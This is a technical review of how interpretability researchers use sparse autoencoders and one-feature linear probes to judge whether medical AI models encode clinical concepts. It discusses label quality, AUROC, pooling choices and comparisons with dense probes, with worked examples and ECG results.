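# Linear probes on single sparse features as a test of whether medical AI models encode clinical concepts

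## Sparse features, clinical labels and what the test asks

A medical AI model converts a patient's data into long lists of numbers before it produces a diagnosis, a risk score or a line of text. Interpretability researchers, who study what these numbers represent, use a tool called a sparse autoencoder to break the lists into thousands of components called features. They then check whether one feature alone predicts a medical label, such as a billing code for heart failure. If it does, they often conclude that the model encodes heart failure. How well the check supports that conclusion depends on what the features and labels are, and on what "encodes" means, since the word covers several claims, some of which can be true when others are false.

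### Activations and superposition

The models differ mainly in their input. Language models take free text. *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* (Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues, 2026) runs eleven openly available models on discharge summaries, the notes that doctors write when a patient leaves hospital. Health-record models take a coded history. The model in *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath, 2026) processes a sequence of tokens, each standing for one event, such as a sedative or a high level of troponin (a protein that damaged heart muscle releases). The model in *CADENCE* (Duan, Al-Kindi and Naik, 2026) takes electrocardiograms (ECGs), the electrical traces of the heartbeat, and cuts each of the twelve leads into pieces a tenth of a second long, giving 1,200 pieces per recording. Image models take X-rays and scans.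 *Mammo-SAE* (2025) uses mammograms, and *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (Wesp, Holland and colleagues, 2026) uses slices of CT and MRI scans.

At each layer, the model computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for every token or image patch. In the ECG model, a single recording produces 1,200 activations of 768 entries each, or 921,600 numbers per layer. Pooling reduces the values across all tokens or patches to one value per patient.

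Most entries of the vector, or "neurons", don't stand for a single finding. Wu, Wu and Sun (2024), in *Beyond Label Attention*, give a clinical example from a model that assigns diagnosis codes to hospital notes. A mechanism that scores how relevant each word is to a code picked out the seemingly irrelevant word "and" as evidence for postoperative wound infection. When they decomposed the vector for that "and", they found a component for failed wound healing mixed in with everything else the vector held.

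The usual explanation is superposition, the storage of more features than the vector has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed it in very small networks that had to represent five input properties in two dimensions. When the properties were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each property was rare, the network kept all five, as directions arranged in a pentagon. These directions overlap, so each property produces a weak signal for its neighbours. This causes little error because rare properties seldom occur together. The number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so larger vectors can store far more features. With features stored this way, a single neuron responds to a mixture of unrelated things.

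Most diagnoses are absent from most patients, so superposition seems likely in models trained on medical data, but this is still only an expectation. Elhage and colleagues used synthetic data and called it very unclear what carries over to real networks. *MedSAE* (2025), a study of a chest X-ray model, likewise treats superposition, and the idea that concepts correspond to straight-line directions, as hypotheses that may not hold everywhere. If a model represents some condition in a more complicated form, a single feature may not pick it out, and a failed search would not prove that the information is missing.

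### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a second, much simpler network that researchers train on the activations of the first. It tries to undo the mixing by rebuilding each activation from a few entries in a large dictionary. In the version that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, describe, the encoder and the decoder are

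$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}})\big)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

Here $x$ is the activation, a vector of $d$ numbers, and $b_{\text{pre}}$ is a learned vector of the same length that the encoder subtracts from $x$. The encoder matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ has $n$ rows and $d$ columns, with $n$ usually several times larger than $d$. Each row produces the score for one feature. TopK keeps the $k$ largest scores and sets the rest to zero, which gives $z$, the list of feature values. The decoder matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$ has $d$ rows and $n$ columns, and column $i$ is the direction for feature $i$. The decoder multiplies each nonzero value in $z$ by its feature's direction, adds up the results, and adds back $b_{\text{pre}}$ to get $\hat{x}$, an approximation of the original activation.

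Training adjusts the two matrices and $b_{\text{pre}}$ to shrink the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between the activation and its copy:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2$$

There are other ways to keep $z$ sparse. Wu and colleagues add a penalty proportional to the sum of the feature values, which pushes most of them to zero. Duan and colleagues fix the number of active features only on average over a batch of inputs, so that a complicated stretch of ECG can have more of them than a flat one. The sizes vary a good deal:

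| Input | Work | Numbers per activation | Features | Active at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coded health records | Sainsbury and colleagues | 384 | 3,072 | 16 |
| ECGs | Duan and colleagues | 768 | 8,192 | 128 on average |
| Mammograms | *Mammo-SAE* | 2,048 | 16,384 | no fixed number (penalty) |

The autoencoder is trained without diagnoses, so if one of its 8,192 features turns out to follow atrial fibrillation, nobody fitted that feature to the label. This is a large part of the test's appeal. But the loss doesn't reward medical meaning either. A feature can follow a scanner setting or a note template, so long as it helps to rebuild the activation. Good reconstruction is therefore no sign that the features mean anything, as a control by Wesp and colleagues shows. They trained sparse autoencoders on an image model with random weights, which had learned nothing, and the best autoencoder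 still accounted for 91.5% of the variance in the model's activations. On anatomical classification, the same control scored only 0.61 to 0.65, where 0.5 is chance.

### Where the labels come from

A clinical label is an annotation meant to record a condition, and that condition is the clinical concept. How accurately the label records the condition depends on who or what produced the label.

Diagnosis codes are the most plentiful source of clinical labels. Hospitals use these codes, which come from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), for billing and reporting as well as for treatment. A trained coder assigns them after reading the notes, so each code reflects a human judgement. But Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out that the list for one hospital stay often includes codes copied from earlier stays or added for billing. They kept only the primary code of each note and grouped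 the codes into 17 broad chapters, such as diseases of the circulatory system. This removes a lot of noise, but it also changes what the test measures, because a feature that separates circulatory from respiratory patients may not separate heart failure from a heart attack.

Timing is another weakness of codes. *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) linked X-rays to hospital records and counted a patient as having heart failure if the code appeared on any admission. Some of the X-rays labelled positive may therefore predate the disease.

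For X-rays, labels for findings such as pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) usually come from software that scans the radiologist's written report. Kim and colleagues used one such program, CheXpert, and discarded every finding that a report left uncertain or did not mention. One CheXpert category, "support devices", marks tubes and lines rather than a disease. The chest X-ray study *Cross-modal triage network* (2026) attributes the divergence between its benchmark results and its audit by clinicians mainly to noise in automated labels.

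ECG researchers can often compute a label from the recording. Duan and colleagues apply standard cut-offs to machine measurements, so a heartbeat whose main spike lasts too long is labelled "wide QRS". Such labels contain few paperwork errors, but they describe the shape of a signal and don't establish a diagnosis. Direct annotation by experts probably comes closest to the concept, but it yields smaller datasets. *Mammo-SAE* uses about 20,000 mammogram images with masses and suspicious calcifications marked. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three physicians judge whether each of 400 cases was a medical hazard.

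Outcomes, especially death, are another kind of label. Whether a patient died is about as certain as anything in a medical record, but death doesn't correspond to a single clinical concept. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) reports that 385 of 479 commonly active features in an intensive-care model had a statistically significant association, positive or negative, with death. The features associated with higher risk reflected conditions as different as acid build-up in the blood, kidney injury and dependence on drugs that raise blood pressure. A feature that tracks any one of these can easily predict death. Outcome labels are also prone to leakage, because an order for comfort care near the end of a stay strongly suggests that the patient will die.

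### AUROC and linear probes

The usual score is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the label gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, with ties counting half:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P(s^{+} > s^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(s^{+} = s^{-})$$

where $s^{+}$ is the score of the patient with the label and $s^{-}$ the score of the other. A coin toss gets 0.5 and perfect separation gets 1. Ties matter here, because a sparse feature is exactly zero for many inputs.

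AUROC does not depend on how common the condition is. Suppose a feature with a fairly high AUROC flags 80% of patients with a condition and 10% of those without it. If one patient in a hundred has the condition, only about one flag in thirteen is correct.

The score is computed on the output of a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of a model's internal numbers, with weights fitted to labelled examples while the model stays fixed. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced probes as a general tool for image networks and compared them to thermometers placed at many points in a model. They use a probe to answer the question, "Is there any information about factor ___ present in this part of the model?" A dense probe takes the whole activation vector as input, and a one-feature probe takes the value of a single feature.

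### What "encodes" can mean

Suppose a paper states that a model encodes heart failure. It may mean that the label is readable: given the activations and enough labelled patients, a classifier can recover it. It may mean that one feature carries the information on its own. Or it may mean that the model uses that feature, so that its output would change if the feature did. (Philosophers ask for more still before they call something a representation, for instance that it can be wrong.)

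A dense probe tests only whether the label can be read from the features together. It can combine weak signals from hundreds of features and score very well even when no single feature predicts the label well. *ECG-InterpBench* (Duan, 2026) therefore measures single features separately. A one-feature probe tests whether one feature carries the label. Neither kind of probe involves the model's output, so neither can show whether the model uses what the probe found. Showing that requires an intervention, such as setting the feature to zero and observing what changes.

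Kim and colleagues found that how well a linear probe can read a patient attribute from a model's activations is a poor guide to how much a classifier relies on that attribute. Averaged over six image models, a linear probe could tell a patient's sex from a chest X-ray with an AUROC of 0.942. When they removed the part of each activation that sex predicts linearly and retrained a classifier for findings such as fluid around the lungs, the classifier's AUROC fell by less than 0.001. Heart failure was harder to read, at 0.774, but removing it lowered the classifier's AUROC by 0.018, the largest drop among the 24 attributes they tried. These results come from linear classifiers on top of frozen models, and a small nonlinear network could still recover sex after the removal, so they do not show what a whole deployed system relies on.

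The results of Basu and colleagues look even starker. A dense probe separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982, while the same model's written answers caught 65 of the 144 hazards, or 45%. This gap may not mean that the model recognized the hazards missing from its answers, because the probe could have relied partly on where the cases came from. A physician had made up 132 of the 144 hazards as vignettes, while 188 of the 256 harmless cases were real patient messages. A classifier that only told vignettes from real messages would score about 0.83. The probe detected something beyond that difference, but it is hard to say how much of it concerns medical danger.

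The three claims support different decisions for someone auditing a medical model before a hospital relies on it. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* reports that age, race and sex are readable from the internal features of disease-detection models across several kinds of medical image. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, had warned that it was unclear how to establish whether a model uses such information. An auditor who doesn't check whether the model uses it may choose the wrong fix. When Kim and colleagues removed heart failure, atrial fibrillation and age together, the classifiers' performance fell by 0.026 and the performance gaps between sexes and age groups did not narrow.

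If an auditor sets an alarm to go off whenever a "pneumothorax feature" is active, that one feature must carry the finding, or the alarm will miss patients in whom other features represent it. Turning the feature down can correct the model only if the model uses it. Even if a feature passes every test, the model's advice may still be bad. *Application of Sparse Autoencoders to Enhance Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Metzger, Patil and colleagues, 2026) therefore classes sparse autoencoders as tools for auditing a finished model, which can raise a suspicion about a recommendation but cannot establish that it is correct or safe.

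## How a probe on one feature is trained and scored

A one-feature probe has two adjustable numbers, a weight and an intercept, so fitting one is almost instant. Its score depends mostly on steps outside the fit, above all on how researchers reduce a whole note or recording to a single value.

### From a record to a score

For one clinical label, say heart failure, the usual procedure has six steps:

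1. Run the medical model on every note, recording or image, and save the activations at one layer.
2. Encode the activations with the sparse autoencoder, which gives a list of feature values for each token or patch.
3. Pool each feature's values, so that every patient has one number per feature.
4. Fit a logistic probe that predicts the label from the first feature alone.
5. Repeat the fit for every other feature in the dictionary.
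6. Keep the feature with the best score.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) worked with 113 yes/no datasets of ordinary text. To shorten the search for the best single feature for a dataset, they fitted one-feature probes only for the 128 features whose average values differed most between positive and negative examples.

The reported score should come from patients whose data were not used to fit the probe or choose the feature, because the best of several thousand features scores well partly by luck. The data also have to be split by patient, because two notes about one person share a medical history and a random split of notes could put one on each side. Vaidyanathan and colleagues divided their 8,617 discharge summaries by patient, made their choices on one half and computed every reported number on the other.

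The choice of negative examples also matters. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a probe for politicians. The probe cannot distinguish a feature for politicians from one for anything political if the dataset contains only people's names, or from one for people in general if the negatives are random words. Similarly, a feature for any lung abnormality would separate collapsed lungs from healthy ones about as well as a pneumothorax feature would. The difference would show up only if the negatives included other lung diseases.

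### Fitting the weight and the intercept

The usual formula comes from Gao and colleagues, who assembled 61 yes/no tasks for language models, including occupations of people listed in Wikidata and questions from tests of moral judgement. For each task they looked for

$$\min_{i,\,w,\,b}\; -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\,y\log\sigma(w z_i+b)+(1-y)\log\big(1-\sigma(w z_i+b)\big)\Big]$$

Here $y$ is the label, 1 or 0, and $z_i$ is the value of feature $i$. The function $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$ turns any number into a probability, so $\sigma(wz_i+b)$ is the probability of a positive label that the probe assigns to an example. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over all examples. The whole expression is the cross-entropy. It is close to zero when the probe gives high probability to the correct labels, and it has no upper limit when the probe is confident and wrong. (The paper prints the formula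 without the minus sign, but minimizing it makes sense only with the sign in place.)

Minimizing over $w$ and $b$ is ordinary logistic regression with one input. Minimizing over $i$ means running that regression for every feature and keeping the lowest loss.

Gao and colleagues fit each regression with the Newton-Raphson method. The method starts from a guess, uses the slope and curvature of the loss there to move to where the minimum would be if the loss were quadratic, and repeats. Each regression has two unknowns, so each step only requires solving two equations. This speed matters because their largest autoencoder has 16 million features, and testing each one on 61 tasks takes almost a billion regressions.

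The fit can have no finite best value for $w$, which is likely when a diagnosis is rare. For example, if a feature fires (takes a value above zero) on three positive patients and no negative ones, increasing $w$ always lowers the loss. The researcher then has to penalize large weights or stop the search early.

Gao and colleagues designed the metric to grade autoencoders. They picked properties that a good dictionary should contain and checked whether some feature matched each one. Clinical studies use the same calculation but take the dictionary as given and treat a good match as evidence about the medical model. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the metric "leans on strong assumptions about what kinds of features are natural", and this limitation is more serious in clinical studies. People created a hospital's heart failure code for their own purposes, and a model might instead group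 patients by fluid overload and by weak pumping, with a clean feature for each. Every one-feature probe for the code would then score poorly even though both the model and the dictionary work well, so a low score is hard to interpret.

They also call the metric "quite noisy" and suggest using a wider range of better tasks. In the metric's favour, scores improved as the autoencoder trained, although the training used no labels. The features also scored better than the individual entries of the raw activation, which gave a baseline loss of 0.600.

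A cross-entropy loss means little unless the reader knows how often the label is positive. *SPARC* (Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini, 2025) applied the formula to autoencoders that share one set of features across several image and text models. It used 432 labels from a large photo collection, each with at least 50 positive images, and compared the average losses with 0.693, the loss from always answering 50% when half of the examples are positive. If only one example in ten is positive, always answering 10% already gives 0.325, so a loss of 0.32 would be almost no improvement, though it would be a strong result on balanced labels.

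Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues also warn that a lower loss doesn't necessarily mean better or more interpretable features, and their results support this. Their full method, which aims to make each feature stand for the same thing in all three of the models they compare, scored 0.80 on a measure of such agreement. A stripped-down version scored only 0.17 but had lower probe losses in all three models.

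### Why the fit leaves the AUROC unchanged

The AUROC depends only on the order in which a score ranks patients. If $w$ is positive, $\sigma(wz+b)$ increases with $z$, so the probe ranks patients exactly as the feature alone does, including ties. If $w$ is negative, the order reverses, and if $w$ is zero, all patients tie. If the feature has an AUROC of $A$, the probe's AUROC is therefore $A$, $1-A$ or 0.5 in these three cases, regardless of the labels or how carefully the probe is fitted.

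A study that reports only AUROCs doesn't need the regression. Duan and colleagues compute the AUROC directly from each feature's pooled values. They also fold it, replacing any value below 0.5 with one minus that value. A feature that turns off in atrial fibrillation then counts as much as one that turns on. This is reasonable for measuring association, but a feature that turns off in atrial fibrillation may well detect normal rhythm, so it would be odd to call it an atrial fibrillation feature.

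Folding and fitting can give a feature opposite signs. In logistic regression on a single feature, the weight has the same sign as the average for positive patients minus the average for negative patients. Suppose a feature is 100 in a tenth of positive patients and zero in the rest, while it is 1 in half of the negative patients and zero in the rest. The positives have the higher average, so the weight is positive. But most positive patients rank below half of the negatives, and the fitted probe's AUROC is 0.325, even on the data used to fit it. Folding reverses the sign and gives 0.675.

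The fit does affect the cross-entropy. It also affects calibration (the agreement between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies) and the threshold above which the probe flags a patient, both of which are needed to use the probe.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 discharge notes, 100 are positive for some diagnosis. To keep the arithmetic simple, the feature has only two values, firing and not firing. It fires on 70% of the positive notes and 5% of the negative ones.

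| | Feature fires | Feature silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive notes | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Negative notes | 45 | 855 | 900 |

For the AUROC, draw one positive and one negative note at random. With probability 0.70 × 0.95 = 0.665 the feature fires on the positive note only, which is a correct ranking. With probability 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.035 it fires on both, and with probability 0.30 × 0.95 = 0.285 on neither. Both cases are ties and count half. The total is 0.665 + 0.160 = 0.825. For any yes/no feature this simplifies to

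$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\frac{1+\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}}{2}=\frac{1+0.70-0.05}{2}=0.825$$

where TPR and FPR are the shares of positive and negative notes on which the feature fires.

With a yes/no feature, the best weight and intercept also follow directly from the counts. The intercept is the log-odds of the diagnosis among the silent notes, and the weight is what the feature's firing adds to it:

$$b=\ln\frac{30}{855}\approx-3.35,\qquad w=\ln\frac{70}{45}-b\approx3.79$$

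The probe thus assigns a probability of 61% to notes where the feature fires and 3.4% to the others, matching the observed rates. Its cross-entropy is about 0.208 nats (units based on the natural logarithm). A probe that ignored the feature and always predicted 10% would have a cross-entropy of 0.325 nats, so using the feature reduces the loss by a little over a third.

AUROC and cross-entropy can disagree about which feature is best. A second feature might fire on 95% of the positive notes but also on 28% of the negative ones. Its AUROC would be 0.835, slightly higher than the first feature's. Its cross-entropy would be 0.233, clearly worse, because it gives 252 false alarms and the probe can assign a probability of only 27% to the notes where it fires. A researcher who selects by cross-entropy, as Gao and colleagues do, would keep the first feature even though the second has the higher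 AUROC.

If the first feature is used at a hospital where only 1% of notes are positive, and it still fires on 70% of positive and 5% of negative notes, its AUROC stays at 0.825. But among 1,000 notes, it now fires on 7 positive notes and about 50 negative ones, so its precision, the share of notes it fires on that are positive, falls from 61% to about 12%. The original probe still assigns a 61% probability to each of these notes. Lowering the intercept to about −5.75, with the weight unchanged, corrects the probabilities. No note then scores above 50%, so a hospital using that threshold would flag none.

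The change in precision also makes a rule of thumb for interpreting one-feature probes less reliable. Gurnee and colleagues score their probes by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall (recall is the share of positives that the probe finds). They suggest that high recall with low precision points to a feature that covers several unrelated things or something broader than the label, while high precision with low recall points to something narrower. In the worked example, F1 falls from 0.65 to 0.21 when the diagnosis becomes rarer, and the pattern shifts towards "too broad" although the feature has not changed. For rare diagnoses, the rule needs a test set with a known and fairly balanced share of positives, or it will make most features look too broad.

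### Values before or after the sparsity rule

A probe can use either the encoder's score for a feature or the value left after a sparsity rule, such as TopK, sets most scores to zero. Gao and colleagues fit their probes to the scores before the rule is applied, while Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues fit theirs to the values after it.

Before the rule is applied, the score is a weighted sum of the activation's entries, so the probe is a linear probe on the activation itself, with a direction that the autoencoder has fixed in advance. Ties are very rare. After the rule is applied, most values are zero. With TopK, a feature may be zero at a token because its score was low or because enough other features scored higher there, so a score of 2.0 may be kept at one token and set to zero at another.

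How much this matters depends on the patients for whom the feature is zero. In the worked example, the feature is zero on both notes in 28.5% of pairs, and these ties contribute 0.1425 to the AUROC. Suppose a fixed cut-off had turned low scores into zeros. Restoring those scores would raise the AUROC to 0.97 if they ranked all the tied pairs correctly, or lower it to 0.68 if they ranked them all wrongly.

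Both versions are valid, but they support different claims. People usually decide what a feature means by looking at the inputs on which it fires, so a claim about "the pneumothorax feature" concerns the values after the rule. A high AUROC computed on the values before the rule may depend on small scores that the autoencoder discards and nobody has looked at. Kantamneni and colleagues also tried recording only whether a feature fired, as in the worked example, and found that it did not significantly help.

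The autoencoder's settings also affect the score. In GPT-2 small, a language model with 768 numbers per activation, Gao and colleagues got better probe scores as they allowed more features to be active at once, but the scores got worse again at 512 active features. Kantamneni and colleagues also found that probes did better on autoencoders with more active features. A larger dictionary generally helped in Gao and colleagues' work but made little difference in Kantamneni and colleagues'. A difference in scores between two medical studies may therefore come from their autoencoders rather than their medical models.

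### Pooling over tokens

A discharge note may have thousands of tokens, each with its own feature value, but a clinical label applies to the whole note. The most common ways to get one value per note are to take the average over tokens, the maximum, or the value at the last token.

Duan and colleagues take each feature's maximum value over the 1,200 pieces of an ECG, because many abnormalities are brief and an average would dilute them. Suppose a feature has a value of 5 on the one piece that contains an extra heartbeat and 0 everywhere else. Its average over the recording is about 0.004. In a second recording with no extra heartbeat, the feature has a background value of 0.01 throughout, so ranking by average puts the second recording above the first. Ranking by maximum puts the first recording on top, with a value of 5 against 0.01.

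Maxima can also mislead when records differ in length, because a longer note gives a feature more chances to fire by accident. If a feature fires spuriously at one token in 2,000, independently, it fires at least once in 22% of notes with 500 tokens and in 92% of notes with 5,000. Such a feature measures note length, and it will predict diagnoses if sicker patients have longer notes. Duan and colleagues avoid this problem because all their recordings have the same number of pieces, but studies of free text need to check for it.

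The last token is a common choice for language models because they read from left to right, so its activation can draw on all the preceding text. Kantamneni and colleagues use it for most of their experiments. Vaidyanathan and colleagues reject it because they argue that the final token mainly serves to predict the next word and doesn't summarize the note. The last token can also mislead when the classes differ in how their texts end. In a dataset of human and AI-written text, Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that separated the two with an AUROC of 0.82 but fired mostly on punctuation. The AI texts were more likely to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space.

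Averaging a feature's activations over a record hides where in the record the feature fired and what was around it. Gurnee and colleagues point out that after averaging over French sentences, a probe for "French" cannot distinguish a feature for French nouns from one for French verbs, since every sentence has both. Similarly, in a discharge note, a feature for drugs given after a stroke could be mistaken for a feature for stroke.

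Vaidyanathan and colleagues average the activations over the note and then run the autoencoder once on the result. This order does not affect the scores before the TopK sparsity rule is applied, because the score of an average is the average of the scores, but it can make a large difference afterwards. A feature that scores 6 at one token in a hundred and zero elsewhere scores only 0.06 on the averaged activation. Features that score a steady 0.5 throughout the note can easily push it out of the top $k$, which sets its value for the note to zero. If the researchers had encoded each token separately and taken the maximum, the value would have been 6. Averaging first probably favours features for the general topic of a note over features for a single decisive sentence.

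Kantamneni and colleagues measured how much pooling can change a conclusion by comparing probes on 128 features with a set of standard classifiers on the raw activations. When both used only the last token, the feature probes did better on 2.2% of datasets. When the feature probes could use the maximum over all tokens, this rose to 19.6%. It dropped to 8.7% when the researchers added a pooling method for the raw activations too, a probe that learns how much weight to put on each token. More than half of the apparent wins therefore came from comparing a pooled method with an unpooled one.

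Duan and colleagues take the maximum of each feature but average the raw activations, so part of any difference between the two probes may come from the pooling rather than the representation. They had some reason for this choice, since Kantamneni and colleagues found that taking the maximum of each raw entry works badly.

Researchers must also decide which part of a health record to pool. Sainsbury and colleagues found that probes on features predicted death better than dense probes when both could use a patient's full sequence of events. When the input was limited to time windows that exclude traces of the outcome, the dense probes did as well or better.

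### Probes on several features

If two or three features share a concept, a one-feature probe misses part of it. A k-feature probe therefore uses a small set $I$ of $k$ features:

$$p=\sigma\Big(\sum_{i\in I}w_i z_i+b\Big)$$

Gurnee and colleagues introduced this approach as k-sparse probing. They used it to probe the neurons of seven language models for more than 100 properties of text. Gao and colleagues note that their method is similar but always uses $k=1$ and probes autoencoder features instead of neurons.

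The difficulty is the choice of the set. A dictionary of 8,192 features contains about 34 million pairs and $3\times10^{17}$ sets of five, far too many to try. The simplest shortcut ranks features one by one, by the difference between their average values in the two groups:

$$\Delta_i=\big|\,\bar z_i^{+}-\bar z_i^{-}\,\big|$$

where $\bar z_i^{+}$ is the average value of feature $i$ over the positive training examples and $\bar z_i^{-}$ its average over the negative ones. Kantamneni and colleagues keep the top 16 features when they want a probe that people can easily inspect and the top 128 when they want accuracy.

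This rule is quick, but it favours features with large values. If the feature in the worked example has a value of 1 whenever it fires, its mean differs by 0.65 between positive and negative notes. Another feature might have a value of 20 when it fires, but fire on only 10% of positive notes and 5% of negative ones. Its mean differs by 1.0, so it ranks first even though its AUROC is only 0.525. Rescaling all features to the same spread before ranking reduces the problem. The rule also ranks each feature separately, so it may select many near-copies of one feature.

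The other common method fits one probe to all features at once with an L1 penalty, a term in the loss proportional to the sum of the absolute weights. The penalty drives most weights to exactly zero, and the researcher keeps the $k$ features with the largest remaining weights. Since a second copy of a feature adds nothing to the prediction, this method tends to pick features that complement each other. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) used it with $k$ from 1 to 15 to find features for the first letter of a word. For $k=1$, they got similar results with a different method, which picks the feature whose encoder direction is closest to the direction of a dense probe.

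Gurnee and colleagues describe several other ways to choose the $k$ neurons. One ranks neurons by mutual information, which measures how much knowing a neuron's value reduces uncertainty about the label. Another is adaptive thresholding, which trains a probe on many neurons, drops those with the smallest weights, and retrains, repeating until $k$ remain. For small $k$, they also use an optimization algorithm that provably finds the best set among the candidates it receives. To save computing time, the last two methods start from a shortlist of neurons with large mean differences, so these methods can miss a neuron that is useful only in combination with others. Whichever method they use, Gurnee and colleagues then fit a new logistic probe to the chosen $k$ neurons.

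The way the score grows with $k$ can show whether a concept is split across features. Chanin and colleagues found that the F1 for "starts with L" jumped when they went from one feature to two, because the autoencoder had one feature for uppercase L and another for lowercase. The F1 for the letter N did not jump.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues take the signed mean difference for every feature in the dictionary and convert the whole list back into a single direction in the model's activations, which they call a "concept center". Because this direction combines many features, its behaviour is not direct evidence about the single best feature, for which they report a separate AUROC.

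A dense probe uses the whole activation rather than one feature. For the ECG model of Duan and colleagues, it has 768 weights and an intercept. Because it has so many numbers to fit, a dense probe needs more labelled patients than a single-feature probe, and some penalty on large weights.

A one-feature probe on scores from before the sparsity rule is a special case of the dense probe, because $wz_i+b$ is then a weighted sum of the activation's entries plus a constant. This remains true when the scores are averaged over tokens. On the training data, the best dense probe therefore never has a higher cross-entropy than the best one-feature probe, though it can do worse on new patients if it has fitted noise. This guarantee doesn't hold for values after the rule or for maxima over tokens, even on the training data, because a weighted sum of averaged activations cannot in general reproduce them.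 Vaidyanathan and colleagues describe their dense probe as an upper bound on what any linear method can extract from a layer. A single feature after TopK is not a linear function of the activation, so it could in principle exceed that bound.

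## One feature compared with the whole representation

An AUROC of 0.88 for a single feature is hard to judge by itself. If a dense probe on the same activations scores 0.89, the feature captures nearly all the information about the diagnosis that a linear method can read, but if the dense probe scores 0.99, the feature misses much of it. If a single neuron (one entry of the raw activation) also scores 0.88, the researchers could have found an equally good predictor without a sparse autoencoder.

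### What each comparison measures

When a probe on the best single feature performs much worse than the dense probe, the information may be spread across several features, or the autoencoder may have lost it, since it never reconstructs the activation perfectly. A probe on all the features at once helps distinguish these cases. If it matches the dense probe, the autoencoder kept the information but no single feature holds it. If it also performs worse, the autoencoder has probably lost some of the information.

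Comparing the autoencoder's best feature with the best neuron tests the autoencoder rather than the medical model. If the autoencoder undoes superposition, that feature should predict a diagnosis better than the neuron does.

Some studies divide one AUROC by the other, which flatters the weaker predictor because a coin toss already scores 0.5. A fairer figure is the share of the dense probe's advantage over chance that the feature keeps:

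$$s=\frac{A_{\text{feature}}-0.5}{A_{\text{dense}}-0.5}$$

A single feature with an AUROC of 0.80 has 89% of the AUROC of a dense probe at 0.90, but only 75% of the probe's advantage over chance, once 0.5 is subtracted from both scores. Vaidyanathan and colleagues make the same adjustment when they measure how well their results carry over from discharge notes to questions written by patients. AUROC doesn't measure information, so the 75% is only a rough guide to how much of the dense probe's information the feature holds.

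### How close one feature comes to a dense probe

For their main experiment, Vaidyanathan and colleagues used at most 1,000 notes for each of the 17 ICD chapters from MIMIC-IV, a research database of records from a Boston hospital. They searched five Qwen models and six Gemma models, with 4 to 30 billion parameters, for the feature that best separated each chapter's notes from all the others. At the best layer, the best single feature reached an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.92 in the Qwen family and 0.70 to 0.90 in the Gemma family. Dense probes reached an average AUROC of 0.90 to 0.93 across the chapters in ten of the eleven models.

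The paper's conclusion that one feature can represent most of what a dense probe finds is fair for the highest scores but doubtful for the lowest. A feature scoring 0.92 would keep 98% of a dense probe's advantage over chance (0.5) if the probe scored 0.93, while a feature scoring 0.70 would keep only half the advantage of a probe scoring 0.90. The lower Gemma scores may be partly due to smaller dictionaries, which have 16,384 features each, compared with 65,536 to 131,072 for the Qwen models.

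Using more features does not automatically close the gap. The concept center, which combines features from the whole dictionary, scores 0.792 on discharge notes in Qwen3-8B-Base, while the best single feature scores 0.881. The two figures may come from different layers. The concept center's weights are also not fitted to rank the notes, so weak features with large values can outweigh a good one.

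For ECGs, Duan and colleagues report results for each diagnosis, which shows how much the answer varies. They trained their autoencoder on 150,000 recordings and tested the features on about 15,000 recordings from other patients. The labels were 16 diagnoses, which they found by searching for keywords in the ECG machine's automatic report. At the last of the model's six layers, the best feature averaged 0.88 and the dense probe 0.929, so one feature kept about 89% of the dense probe's advantage. The individual diagnoses range from almost all of it to about half:

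| Diagnosis | Best neuron | Best feature | Dense probe | Probe on all features | Share kept by best feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sinus bradycardia (slow heartbeat) | 0.957 | 0.984 | 0.990 | 0.991 | 99% |
| Left bundle branch block | 0.891 | 0.979 | 0.984 | 0.990 | 99% |
| Right bundle branch block | 0.797 | 0.969 | 0.980 | 0.988 | 98% |
| Premature ventricular beats | 0.805 | 0.904 | 0.915 | 0.946 | 97% |
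| Atrial fibrillation | 0.910 | 0.954 | 0.973 | 0.974 | 96% |
| Inferior infarct (damage to the heart's lower wall) | 0.642 | 0.830 | 0.896 | 0.943 | 83% |
| Left ventricular hypertrophy | 0.631 | 0.684 | 0.853 | 0.875 | 52% |

For a slow heartbeat or a bundle branch block (a fault in the pathways that carry the electrical signal for each beat), a single feature does almost as well as the whole activation. For left ventricular hypertrophy, a thickening of the heart's main pumping chamber, it keeps only about half of the whole activation's advantage, and for low voltage it keeps 57%. Doctors recognize these last two conditions largely from the height of the waves, but the preprocessing rescales every lead to the same spread, which removes absolute height before the model receives the recording. The model can therefore detect them only from indirect signs, and the low shares suggest that many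 features each hold a little of the evidence.

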